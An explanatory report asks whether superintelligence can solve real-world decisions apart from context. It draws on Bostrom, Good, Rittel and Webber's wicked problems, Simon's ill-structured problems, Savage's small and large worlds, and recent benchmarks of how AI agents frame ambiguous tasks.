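# Superintelligence and Context: Can Real-World Decisions Be Reduced to Problems a Detached Intelligence Could Solve?

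## What is claimed when intelligence is said to stand apart from context

Superintelligence usually means a system that would far exceed human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the writing about it treats intelligence as one ability that we can describe, rank and increase apart from any body, setting or purpose. This report calls this view the context-free picture. Critics from philosophy, decision theory, biology and computer science object that practical problems do not come already stated, that no formal procedure fully settles what counts as the problem, and that intelligence always belongs to a body with its own surroundings and purposes.

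Take a city whose only public hospital is failing. The wards are short of nurses, the roof leaks, the accounts show a loss every year, and the council asks an advanced AI what to do. Before the AI can compute an answer it needs several things, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a convenient checklist of them. Bostrom, a philosopher, describes an ideal reasoner that starts with a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could turn out) and a probability for each. When evidence comes in, the reasoner drops the worlds that the evidence rules out and rescales the rest. It also has a utility function, which gives every world a number for how desirable it is. For each action *a* open to it, given evidence *e*, it then works out

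EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*, *e*) × U(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*,

and takes the action with the highest total.

An invented example shows how much has to be decided before the arithmetic starts. Suppose the council lists two options, refurbishing the hospital or replacing it with three clinics, and two futures, in which the population holds steady (probability 0.6) or shrinks (0.4). Refurbishment would save 40 lives a year in a steady city and 20 in a shrinking one, while the clinics would save 30 either way. Refurbishment is therefore better on expected lives saved, by 32 to 30. But it costs $80 million and the clinics cost $50 million, so if the council scores by lives saved per $10 million, the clinics are better, by 6 to 4. The ranking changes only because the council scores the options differently. Neither calculation includes options that nobody listed, such as a fast ambulance service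 to the next town.

Someone also has to decide whether patients from outlying villages count, whether to consider five years or fifty, and whether "failing" refers to the losses, the deaths or the resignations. Perhaps the hospital is adequately run and nurses leave because they cannot afford to live nearby, in which case the council has asked about the wrong thing. Either people answer these questions for the AI, or the AI answers them itself by reading council minutes, interviewing nurses and estimating what residents would accept. The two sides disagree about whether answering them itself would just be more computation for the AI or a different kind of activity.

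### Agents, goals and computation

Most of the vocabulary in the dispute comes from AI research. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts in some environment. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it makes good decisions, plans or inferences. Its environment is everything it deals with, which for the hospital adviser includes the ledgers, the staff and the council itself.

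In formal work, a goal is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes. Bostrom places that rule in the agent, as its utility function, while Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place it in the environment, as a reward function that scores each change the agent's action causes. Optimisation is the search for the option that scores highest by such a rule, and in both cases the goal is an input to that search.

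An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without using judgement. A problem is computable if some algorithm gives the right answer in every case after finitely many steps. Some precisely stated problems are not computable. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

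A problem can also be computable but impractical to solve. Bostrom notes that in a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a machine can find a five-line proof by trying all 3,125 combinations, but a fifty-line proof would mean trying about 8.9 × 10³⁴. His ideal reasoner would have even more possibilities to consider. Even if it considered only worlds consisting of a single black-and-white screen, a thousand pixels by a thousand, in empty space, there would be 2 to the power of a million of them, more than all the computations anyone expects to take place in the observable universe. So nobody can build the ideal reasoner, and Bostrom describes AI as the search for shortcuts that come usefully close to it.

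### How proponents state the picture

The earliest of the standard texts are by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good predicted that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he came close to the council's request, suggesting that machines, if "properly 'motivated'", could make "useful political and economic suggestions". He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby.

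I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument treats intelligence as something a designer can increase repeatedly by the same general means. But Good also held that memory and meaning both need physical embodiment in the machine, and he guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

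Many later readers picture intelligence as the line that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continues to the right. Yudkowsky offers it in place of the everyday scale, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He puts those two close together because they have the same brain parts and a chimp could not tell them apart. The line therefore represents both how able a mind is and how much its design differs from ours. When Yudkowsky showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

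In the same essay, Yudkowsky imagines a more detached intelligence, a superintelligence in a box with only a webcam. He expects readers to ask how it could know how to interpret a flat picture. He thinks they ask because they picture a ghost that knows only what someone has told it, and don't try to work out how much one could extract from a grid of bits. He acknowledges that one source of his images is the fictional computer Deep Thought, which started from "I think therefore I am" and had deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone could switch it off. He admits that reasoning from such examples is a fallacy.

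Bostrom is more guarded. He takes general intelligence to mean common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. He tentatively defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, leaving open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. He also distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, summarises: one that does what a human does but faster, one made of many smaller intellects working together, and one that can carry out tasks which people in practice cannot. The forms have different strengths. The collective form, for example, suits work that divides into parallel parts.

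Genewein and colleagues, mainly from Google DeepMind, give the most recent full statement of this view. They place human-level AI and superintelligence on a "continuum of intelligence", guided by a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They also stress that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer.

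### Four claims inside the picture

These texts run together several claims that a reader can accept or reject one at a time:

- We can restate any practical problem as an optimisation problem, with a set of options, a model of what follows from each, and a score to maximise.
- We can assess how able an agent is apart from its body and surroundings.
- Abilities lie on one scale, so that of any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are level.
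- There is a neutral standpoint from which to decide, one that belongs to no particular person, place or interest.

Each claim would let the council conclude something different. If every practical problem can be stated as an optimisation problem, there is a formal version of the hospital question for the AI to work on. If ability is separable from surroundings, the AI's record elsewhere is good evidence of how it will do in this city. If intelligence has a single scale, an AI far above the council's doctors and accountants in general will be above them here too. If the AI can take a neutral standpoint, its answer could be right for the city as a whole, when it might otherwise be right only for the taxpayers or the nurses.

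One can accept that problems have an optimisation version without thinking that people usually find the right one. Bostrom retells the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large seller started an algorithm to sell stock-index futures at a rate tied to a measure of the market's liquidity. High-frequency trading programs passed the contracts among themselves, trading volume rose, and the algorithm, which treated high volume as high liquidity, sold faster. Thirteen minutes after the selling began, an automatic breaker halted trading in the futures. At the worst point, a trillion dollars of market value had vanished. Bostrom notes that the programs were not especially intelligent. He concludes that capable professionals can build a normally sound assumption into an instruction, and that the program will keep following the instruction after the assumption fails.

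Bostrom also shows that one can accept much of this picture without assuming a neutral standpoint. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man may be irrational, but thinks he could still plan superbly. On this view, greater intelligence does not settle whose interests the council should put first.

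Bostrom's 2014 book proposes that we should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely than ours to be true. *Principle of epistemic deference*, a reference entry on the idea, describes this as a heuristic. On this principle, the AI is better placed than we are to judge what will happen if the hospital closes, but it is better placed to judge what the city ought to want only if there are truths about that. Good also thought that people would have to give the machines their aim, which was to serve human beings. Genewein and colleagues remark that even if people could add nothing to a superintelligence's thinking, they would still be needed to get results from it that people find worthwhile.

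Superintelligence doesn't have to be defined on a single scale either. In *Superintelligent* (2016), a reference page he edited with others, Yudkowsky grades performance from subhuman to optimal separately in each domain, or class of problems. A superintelligence has to be either optimal or better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain. In noughts and crosses, for example, it can't beat a person who plays correctly, but it meets the standard by playing perfectly. A system that meets the standard in every domain is ahead of us whether or not there is a common unit for comparing domains. Good's 1965 definition works the same way.

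A person can also accept one of these claims and reject another. A psychologist might rank people by one test score but insist that the score means little for anyone educated differently. That psychologist accepts a scale of intelligence but denies that intelligence is detached from its surroundings. A judge might believe in impartial decisions but deny that anyone reaches them by maximising a number.

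### Three strengths of criticism

Critics differ over which of these claims they reject and how strongly. The strongest criticism is that the idea of context-free intelligence is incoherent and, like "the largest whole number", describes nothing. In the hospital example, this would mean that "the best answer for the city" has no content until somebody brings purposes to it, so no adviser could find the answer by being more detached. Test scores hardly bear on this criticism, because if an AI gave the council excellent advice, the critic could reply that it had first taken on the city's purposes and so was no longer context-free. The relevant evidence is analysis of the terms. A consistent formal definition counts against the criticism, provided that it captures what proponents mean by intelligence.

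Other critics grant that the idea makes sense but argue that no algorithm could realise it. On this view, an experienced mayor may find the right question to ask about the hospital, but no program could do what she does. A proof like Turing's would support this if it showed that the mayor's task contains an uncomputable problem, but the critics would also need reason to think that mayors solve that problem, since otherwise people and machines share the limit. A program that did the mayor's job would be strong evidence against this view. Genewein and colleagues also adopt an assumption, which they call widely accepted, that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. If it holds, and the mayor's thinking is such a process, then some algorithm reproduces her thinking, which would also count heavily against the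 critics' view.

The mildest criticism is that such a system is possible but weaker than its proponents suppose. Proponents already accept a version of this. Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and that physics and computational complexity would limit it. Bostrom's screen of pixels also illustrates a limit of this kind, because a calculation too large to finish still leaves room for good approximations. The two sides still disagree about where the limits fall and how much they matter. Researchers can help answer this by measuring whether AI advice on real hospitals turns out better than experienced managers' advice, how much worse the AI does when nobody has stated the problem for it, and whether more computing power narrows the difference.

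Claims of different strengths are easy to confuse. An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay added a dissenting note beneath it. The editor wrote that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them, and that human scientists might have the advantage there because they could draw on experiences "not translatable into machine language". A faster machine would partly address the complaint about slow progress, but if there really are experiences that no machine could encode, speed would not help with those at all.

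## Well-posed problems and open practical problems

Whether we can restate every practical problem as an optimisation problem depends on what we mean by a problem. Computer scientists have an exact definition, and Zheng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Augmented Complex Problem Solving with Large Language Models*, state it in three parts. A problem has parameters *X*, which describe the case at hand, a space 𝒴 of possible answers, and a condition *P* that an answer must satisfy. The solutions are then the set

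*G* = {*Y* in 𝒴 such that *P*(*Y*; *X*) is true}.

A problem is well-posed when somebody has fixed all three parts before the solving begins.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest path through a network. In a small invented case, an ambulance has to get from a village, A, to the city hospital, D. Five roads connect these and two junctions, B and C: A–B is 4 km long, A–C 2 km, B–C 1 km, B–D 5 km and C–D 8 km. The parameters are the road lengths, the start and the end. The possible answers are the routes from A to D, and the condition is that no other route is shorter. Four routes pass no junction twice. They are 8, 9, 10 and 13 km long, and the shortest is A–C–B–D.

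A computer can find the shortest route without listing every route. Using the method Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, it repeatedly settles the distance to the nearest unsettled junction. C comes first, at 2 km. Going through C cuts the distance to B from 4 km to 3 km, so B is next. Going through B cuts the distance to D from 10 km to 8 km. D is now the nearest junction left, so no untried route to it could be shorter than 8 km, and the computer stops.

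### Whether and where to build a road

Now suppose the villagers complain about the journey, and the council asks whether and where to build a road. One version of this question is still well-posed. If the council will pay for 3 km of new road, and surveyors report that this is enough for a straight road to D from either B or C, a computer can find the ambulance's shortest path with each road. It is 6 km with the road from B and 5 km with the road from C, so the council should build from C. But the council first had to settle several things that the ambulance driver never had to think about.

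One is the list of options. A computer can generate every route from A to D because each is a chain of roads on the map, but no map contains every way of getting help to a sick villager. The council could widen an existing road, keep an ambulance in the village, open a clinic there or send a nurse twice a week, and someone may think of a better option next month.

The council also has to decide what the problem includes, whereas the driver can ignore anything that isn't on the map. A new road brings traffic, and perhaps houses, to the fields it crosses, and it takes trade from the shops on the old road. The hospital is also failing, and if it might close within five years, the council can't sensibly decide about the road without deciding about the hospital too.

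A practical problem may also lack an agreed test of success. Kilometres are easy to measure, but the villagers care about reaching a doctor in time, the treasurer about the cost, and the farmers near C about their land. They could agree on every forecast and still rank the two roads differently. Zheng and colleagues give a milder example from data mining, where the aim is to find "insightful" patterns but nobody has said exactly what makes a pattern insightful.

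The council also has no clear point at which it has finished. Dijkstra's method stops at D because nothing left to try could change the answer. Another survey might always find a cheaper line or a protected species of newt, so in practice the council stops when the budget is due.

The statistician Leonard Savage would have called the 3 km version a small world, meaning a decision for which someone has listed every relevant state and consequence. The council's original question is an open practical problem because people settle its options, boundary and test of success partly while working on it.

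### Wicked problems

The best-known argument that open practical problems differ in kind from the ones scientists solve is in Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at Berkeley, at a time when Americans were protesting against planners' highways and redevelopment schemes. Rittel and Webber thought planners had done well with problems everyone agreed on, such as paving streets and piping clean water, but had then wrongly treated every social problem the same way. They called problems such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves "tame". They called deciding where to put a freeway, and nearly every other question of public policy, "wicked", meaning something like tricky or vicious.

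Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, and their argument rests mainly on four. The most important is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. For example, if people are poor because they lack skills, the trouble lies in education, and one has to ask where in education. If they are poor because they are ill, it lies in the health services. Each way of locating the trouble already suggests a remedy, so the facts a planner needs depend on the remedies the planner has in mind. They conclude that a planner could state the problem completely at the outset only with an inventory of every conceivable solution. They apply this to optimisation models, which need a set of solutions, a set of constraints and a measure of performance. They regard setting these up as "the wicked part of the problem".

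Planners come to understand the problem only by working on solutions, so there is no stopping rule either. They stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Their experiments also have lasting consequences. A chess player who loses can play again, but a city can't easily correct a freeway it built to see how it would work, and an experimental curriculum still affects its pupils when they are adults. Solutions to wicked problems are better or worse, rather than true or false like an answer to an equation. Many people are entitled to judge a plan. They judge it by their own interests and values, and none of them can set a rule for deciding who is right.

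Some of these properties also belong to problems that nobody would call open. Engineers who launch a spacecraft to an exact specification may get only one attempt. A chess program stops searching when its time is up, and a 9 km route is worse than an 8 km one without being false. The claim about formulation is more distinctive, but the argument for it has a gap. Planners need the full inventory of solutions only if they must state the whole problem before starting, rather than restating it as they go. Rittel and Webber recommend treating planning as an argument in which the participants gradually work out the problem and the solution together. The remaining property is disagreement among people who are all entitled to judge, and I know of no counterpart to it in the ambulance driver's problem.

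Rittel and Webber conclude that social problems have no solutions "in the sense of definitive and objective answers". This comes close to the charge that context-free intelligence is incoherent. But some plans may still be better than others by everybody's standards. For example, an AI might find a road that the farmers, the villagers and the treasurer all prefer to the one they would otherwise have built.

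### Problem spaces

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had been writing problem-solving programs since the mid-1950s, had a different picture of what solvers do. *Human Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1971) distinguishes the task environment, the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, the way a particular solver represents it. Each point in the space is a state of knowledge, and the solver moves between points by applying operations. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) defines a problem space more plainly as a mental representation of the problem, a goal, and the actions the solver will consider.

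One of their examples is a puzzle in which the solver replaces letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Someone who tested five a minute would need about a month, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They begin with the column they know most about. Two Ds make 10, so T is 0 and there is 1 to carry, which narrows down the next column.

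People can also save work by representing a problem differently. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament, and the organisers want the draw with the fewest matches. There are too many possible draws to search through. But each match eliminates one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw has exactly 108 matches. The problem was well-posed from the start, but a good representation still made it much easier to solve.

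Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" to the question of how people come up with such a representation. Four decades later Ohlsson still considered their theory the centrepiece of what psychologists know about unfamiliar problems, but he called it "seriously incomplete" and asked again where problem spaces come from. Simon and Newell did argue that the real problem solving continues after someone has chosen a space. Otherwise, since chess problems all share the same space, people who had solved one would find the next one trivial, and they don't.

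### Simon's architect

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) supplies a reply to Rittel and Webber, whose article appeared the same year, though he does not cite them. He lists six features of a well structured problem. A machine could apply a definite test to any proposed solution. The solver can represent the start, the goal and everything in between, the possible moves, and any knowledge it might acquire. Its model of how the world responds to its actions is completely accurate. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

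Simon argues that hardly any problems are well structured. Even chess, he says, is well structured only "in the small", while a player considers a single move. Over a whole game, the player can't calculate the best move, has to rely on rough evaluations, and must rethink after each surprising reply. Simon concludes that the boundary between well structured and ill structured problems is vague, and that problems generally become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. He sees no reason to think that AI would need a new kind of process to deal with ill structured problems.

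Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client names a family size and a budget, but there is no agreed test of a good house, and no list of possible materials could be complete. The architect fills in the problem while designing. Thinking of a house brings to mind the plot, the style and the number of storeys. The architect then divides the design into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, outer covering and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. For the heating, the architect gets the requirements from memory or a handbook: 70 °F indoors, perhaps −5 °F outside, and a figure for how fast heat escapes through the walls. Choosing a system that can replace that heat is now close to a well-posed problem.

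Simon models this with two components. A problem solver works on whatever small problem is in front of it, while a "noticing and evoking mechanism" recognises familiar features of the design and retrieves further constraints, goals and alternatives from memory, interrupting the solver if necessary. He finds the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships. The Sea Lords set the speed, range and armour, and the constructors then consulted engineers, gunnery experts and others, about fourteen departments in all, each of which added its own requirements. If Simon is right, the council doesn't need a list of every conceivable road scheme. Its planners can sketch a route, remember to ask about drainage, find the newts and redraw the route.

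How well this works depends on what guides the retrieval. Simon's answer is recognition, in which a feature of the current design calls up whatever the architect has learned to associate with it. He acknowledges that some requirements may never come to mind and that a later step may undo an earlier one. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who starts with the facade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. An architect who has never worked for a wheelchair user might solve every small problem correctly but put the only bathroom upstairs because wheelchair access never came to mind.

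*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test of how well AI agents question people before planning. By its standard, the architect should have asked about missing facts that would change which plan is feasible or preferable. But the architect can't apply this standard to an unknown fact without already suspecting that the fact exists and seeing what it would change. Checking every possible fact this way would never end, which is one form of what philosophers call the frame problem.

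The architect also has a client, and the navy had a Board that approved the finished design. Simon's process can end because somebody has the authority to accept the result. A council can vote for a road, but the vote doesn't make the farmers and villagers agree on what a good road is, and retrieving more considerations may only give them more to disagree about. Simon therefore responds well to the claim that nobody can begin an open problem without stating all of it, but much less well to Rittel and Webber's point about who is to judge.

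### Hard problems and open problems

Simon's requirement that computation be practicable puts two different difficulties on the same scale. A problem is computationally hard if it takes a great deal of work to solve even once it has been stated exactly. It is open to the extent that people still have to settle its options, its boundary or its test of success.

Chess is a hard problem but not an open one. The rules fix the legal moves and the result of every finished game, so whether White can force a win has a definite answer. The obstacle is the size of the problem space, which Simon and Newell put at perhaps 10¹²⁰. A player's view of the game keeps changing only because the player can't calculate that far. Exact mathematical conjectures are similar, so AI's successes in proving them are better evidence about hard problems than about open ones.

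School timetables in San Francisco come close to the reverse. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) describes how the school district changed its start times, where "the main challenge was not computational but practical". An earlier attempt in Boston had failed because people felt excluded from the process. In the paper's simplified version, ten schools each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible timetables. A parent couldn't look through that many, but a computer can score them all almost instantly if someone gives it a scoring rule. Transport staff want to spread pupils across the three times, families want little to change, and a head teacher may worry about after-school clubs. Many of them discover what they want only when they see a proposal.

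Drossman and colleagues tested whether an AI adviser could find out what such people want. They had language models play parents, head teachers and officials, gave each character a hidden numerical rule for ranking timetables, and generated nearly 3,500 conversations. The adviser found the character's best timetable in 65% of full conversations but in only 17% of single exchanges, even if the character tried to explain everything at once. The number of timetables was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the adviser's questions and proposals. But each conversation involved only one person's preferences, which existed before it began. A real district also has to form some of its preferences as it goes and reconcile those of different people.

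### Framing as work

Framing means choosing what the problem is, which facts are relevant and what would count as solving it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that with current systems, framing remains the responsibility of whoever writes the prompt. It also argues that when a prompt leaves the framing open, coding agents mostly adopt one without mentioning that they had a choice.

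*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell et al., 2026) measured this silence in data analysis. The researchers took 51 prediction tasks and removed the information about which quantity to predict. In a task about bicycle hire, for example, they renamed the column of hire counts "val_1", added an equally plausible column called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict the "value". Five AI agents chose the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the tasks. That is about what guessing between two columns would produce, but the agents never pointed out the ambiguity. When the researchers let them ask a truthful source one question, the agents recovered much of the lost performance, though none reliably knew when a question was necessary. The five models, which include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the newest.

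More recent models do better than this on a harder test. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents the role of an engineer sent by a software supplier to work inside a customer's organisation. In one task, a vice president at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chat box, but neither would help much. The company is losing money because an old program attributes the wrong delays to a contractor, which holds up the company's compensation claims. The vice president has said that this program is outside the project. The agent has to discover the problem from documents and simulated staff, then get permission to fix it. A score of 0 means the customer is no better off, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. Doing exactly what the vice president asked earns at most 0.2.

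The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.56 across the 95 tasks. Yang and colleagues also varied how much they told the agents. The three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when the instructions included the real problem and all the rules and constraints, and between 0.39 and 0.62 when they had to discover the constraints themselves. On the original tasks, replacing a clear statement of the problem with the customer's own, possibly misguided request lowered their scores by at most another 0.08. So these models could often identify the real problem behind a badly framed request, and had more trouble discovering the constraints, the step that Simon assigned to memory and recognition. They had help, however, because experts had decided in advance what the real problem was and left clues to it, and the customer's own measure of success was never in dispute.

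Both the arguments and the tests support the view that framing a problem is skilled work, and that a solver can fail at it while computing everything correctly. They don't show that machines can't do it. Rittel and Webber were writing about human planners, and trained professionals had failed to solve the problems they described, so their list of properties can't by itself separate what people can do from what machines can. Someone who holds that no machine could frame the council's problem needs a further reason, such as that no algorithm could find what is relevant, or that only people with a stake in the city can decide its goals.

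## Small worlds and large worlds in decision theory

Bostrom's ideal reasoner follows the standard rule for choosing once somebody has framed a problem, which is to take the act with the highest expected utility, or probability-weighted value. The version most economists use comes from Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book he first published in 1954. In Savage's version, the expected utility of an act *f* is

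EU(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*f*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and he offers to finish the omelet. The sixth egg may be good or rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three acts and two states give six consequences, which range from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five wasted eggs.

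Savage derived probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences between acts. He showed that if those preferences satisfy seven postulates, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. The best-known idea behind the postulates is the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property whether the Republican or the Democrat won the next election should buy it without waiting for the result. The probabilities are subjective, so two people can satisfy every postulate and still disagree about the odds. The postulates concern how a person's preferences fit together and don't determine which states and acts to include in the decision problem.

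### A flood wall

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a flood wall. Over the council's planning period, there is a 0.1 probability of a flood that would cost $100 million. A wall would cost $8 million and stop the flood. The council wants the smallest expected loss, which is 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million without the wall and $8 million with it, so it should build.

Then an engineer points out that some floods would come over the top of the wall. Their probability is 0.02, which is included in the original 0.1. By the time one comes, people will have built behind the wall because they think the land is safe, and the flood will cost 400. The expected loss with the wall is now 8 + 0.02 × 400 = 16, against 10 without it, so the council should not build it. A resident then suggests buying out the houses on the flood plain at a total cost of 5, which is better than either option.

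The council applied the same rule correctly all three times. The engineer changed the problem's states and consequences, and the resident added an act. A faster computer working on the first version would only have recommended the wall sooner. An AI that had read about other towns' flood walls might well have raised both points itself, but it would have had to remember or investigate before it could compute the right expected loss.

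### Savage's two proverbs

Savage had an answer to simpler complaints of this kind. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, he should split each of his two states into one where it does and one where it doesn't. If a spoiled omelet would force him to make another decision about breakfast, he should replace "break into bowl" with complete plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it is bad. Savage's remedy for any gap in the description is to enlarge it. If people carried this to the limit, each would make only one decision in life, choosing among all possible policies for everything they might ever face.

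Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite one with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought that looking before leaping was the right subject for his theory, but that it was "utterly ridiculous" to carry it to its extreme, because nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. People therefore have to confine their attention to small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one where you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one where there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

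Savage's complaint about picnics and chess concerns human capacity. A machine with more computing power could look further ahead, so its small worlds could be larger than ours. But he had two further worries that more computing power wouldn't obviously remove.

Savage could not formulate criteria for selecting a small world, and he suspected that the choice was "a matter of judgment and experience" for which nobody could give complete and exact principles. If so, programmers can't write down the rules for framing a decision. It doesn't follow that no algorithm could frame one, because a program can learn from examples to do things that its programmers can't put into rules. Savage also remarked that people have a lot of practice at selecting small worlds and largely agree about how to do it, so a program would have plenty of examples to learn from.

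Savage also considered using one world for every decision: the whole history of the universe, past, present and future. He objected that this description was vague and probably couldn't be made precise without ruining its universality. This objection is closer to the charge of incoherence, because Bostrom's ideal reasoner starts with a set of such complete histories. But Savage supported the objection only by appealing generally to mathematical and philosophical experience.

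He then asked whether a small world gives the same answers as the larger world it simplifies. His example is Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000 each, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats owning the convertible as a definite pleasure, but its value to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether anyone in his family falls ill, and what happens to prices. So a consequence in the small world, such as owning the convertible, is an act with uncertain results in the larger one.

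Savage proved that this can distort a person's probabilities even when the person satisfies every postulate. Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet one are equally likely, and having the convertible is worth 3 units of utility to him in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one (the numbers are invented). A ticket that wins the car if the summer is dry is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is wet is worth 0.5. An economist who treats the car as a fixed prize will infer from this threefold difference that Jones's probability of a dry summer is 0.75, when it is 0.5. Jones's bets are consistent, so they don't reveal the mistake. Savage thought people would rarely be misled like this, but he couldn't find a practical test for it, and he called that "ground for caution".

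### Missing probabilities and missing states

The council knew the probability of a flood, but people often have to decide without knowing the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. Savage's theory seems to remove this distinction. As Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), if a person's bets are consistent enough, we can infer probabilities from them even for events without statistics.

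Ellsberg also devised the best-known case in which many people's bets are not orderly. In one version, an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would also rather bet on "not red", which wins on exactly 20 balls, than on "not black". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, so no set of probabilities fits both.

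Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that such a person may have good reasons. They imagine a health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, and who cannot know the exact probabilities. The official could pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them consistently, but would then have to face bereaved parents after relying on made-up numbers. Gilboa and colleagues think that rational beliefs must be supported by evidence as well as consistent. If the evidence is too weak, the official could follow standard practice or choose the option with the least bad worst case. They admit that both approaches have faults, and that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational.

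Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, restricts Savage's theory to small worlds because of how he thinks people get their probabilities. His decision-maker, Alice, starts with gut feelings. She imagines every piece of evidence she might later receive, asks herself what she would then believe, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent. Only then can she derive them all from a single prior, or starting set of probabilities, using Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities on new evidence. On this account, most of the thinking comes before the prior, and applying Bayes' rule is routine calculation. Savage did something similar when he revised his answers to a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais after they turned out to be inconsistent.

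Alice can do this only if she can list the possible evidence in advance, which scientists can't do. Binmore says that nobody would blame Isaac Newton for not considering that a photon might be in two places at once. He compares people who apply Savage's theory everywhere to people who use Euclid's geometry on the surface of the Earth. Euclid's geometry works well for a field, but the angles of a large enough triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Binmore still thinks Savage's theory is as good a modelling tool as any, and he has no objection to using it in game theory, where the rules make the world small.

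Knight's uncertainty and the council's oversight are different problems. In Ellsberg's urn we know every possible colour and lack only the probabilities, whereas the council had a probability for floods but hadn't thought of water coming over the wall. Experiments suggest the two can be hard to separate in practice. Binmore reports that people dislike unknown odds much less when experimenters minimise the chance that someone is rigging the draw. Some earlier subjects may have been allowing for rigging, a possibility the experimenter's description left out. Biologists, including Johannes Jaeger, have since used "large world" more broadly, for surroundings in which living things must work out what matters to them.

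### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the contrast between small and large worlds to defend rules of thumb. He recommends calculation for games of chance, but argues that in a large world a simple rule that ignores some of the information can do better than an elaborate one. Collins notes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that Gigerenzer likes to tell a story about Harry Markowitz, who shared the 1990 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. Markowitz had worked out how to find the portfolio with the highest average return for a given risk. In Gigerenzer's story, he ignored this method when he invested for his own retirement and divided the money equally.

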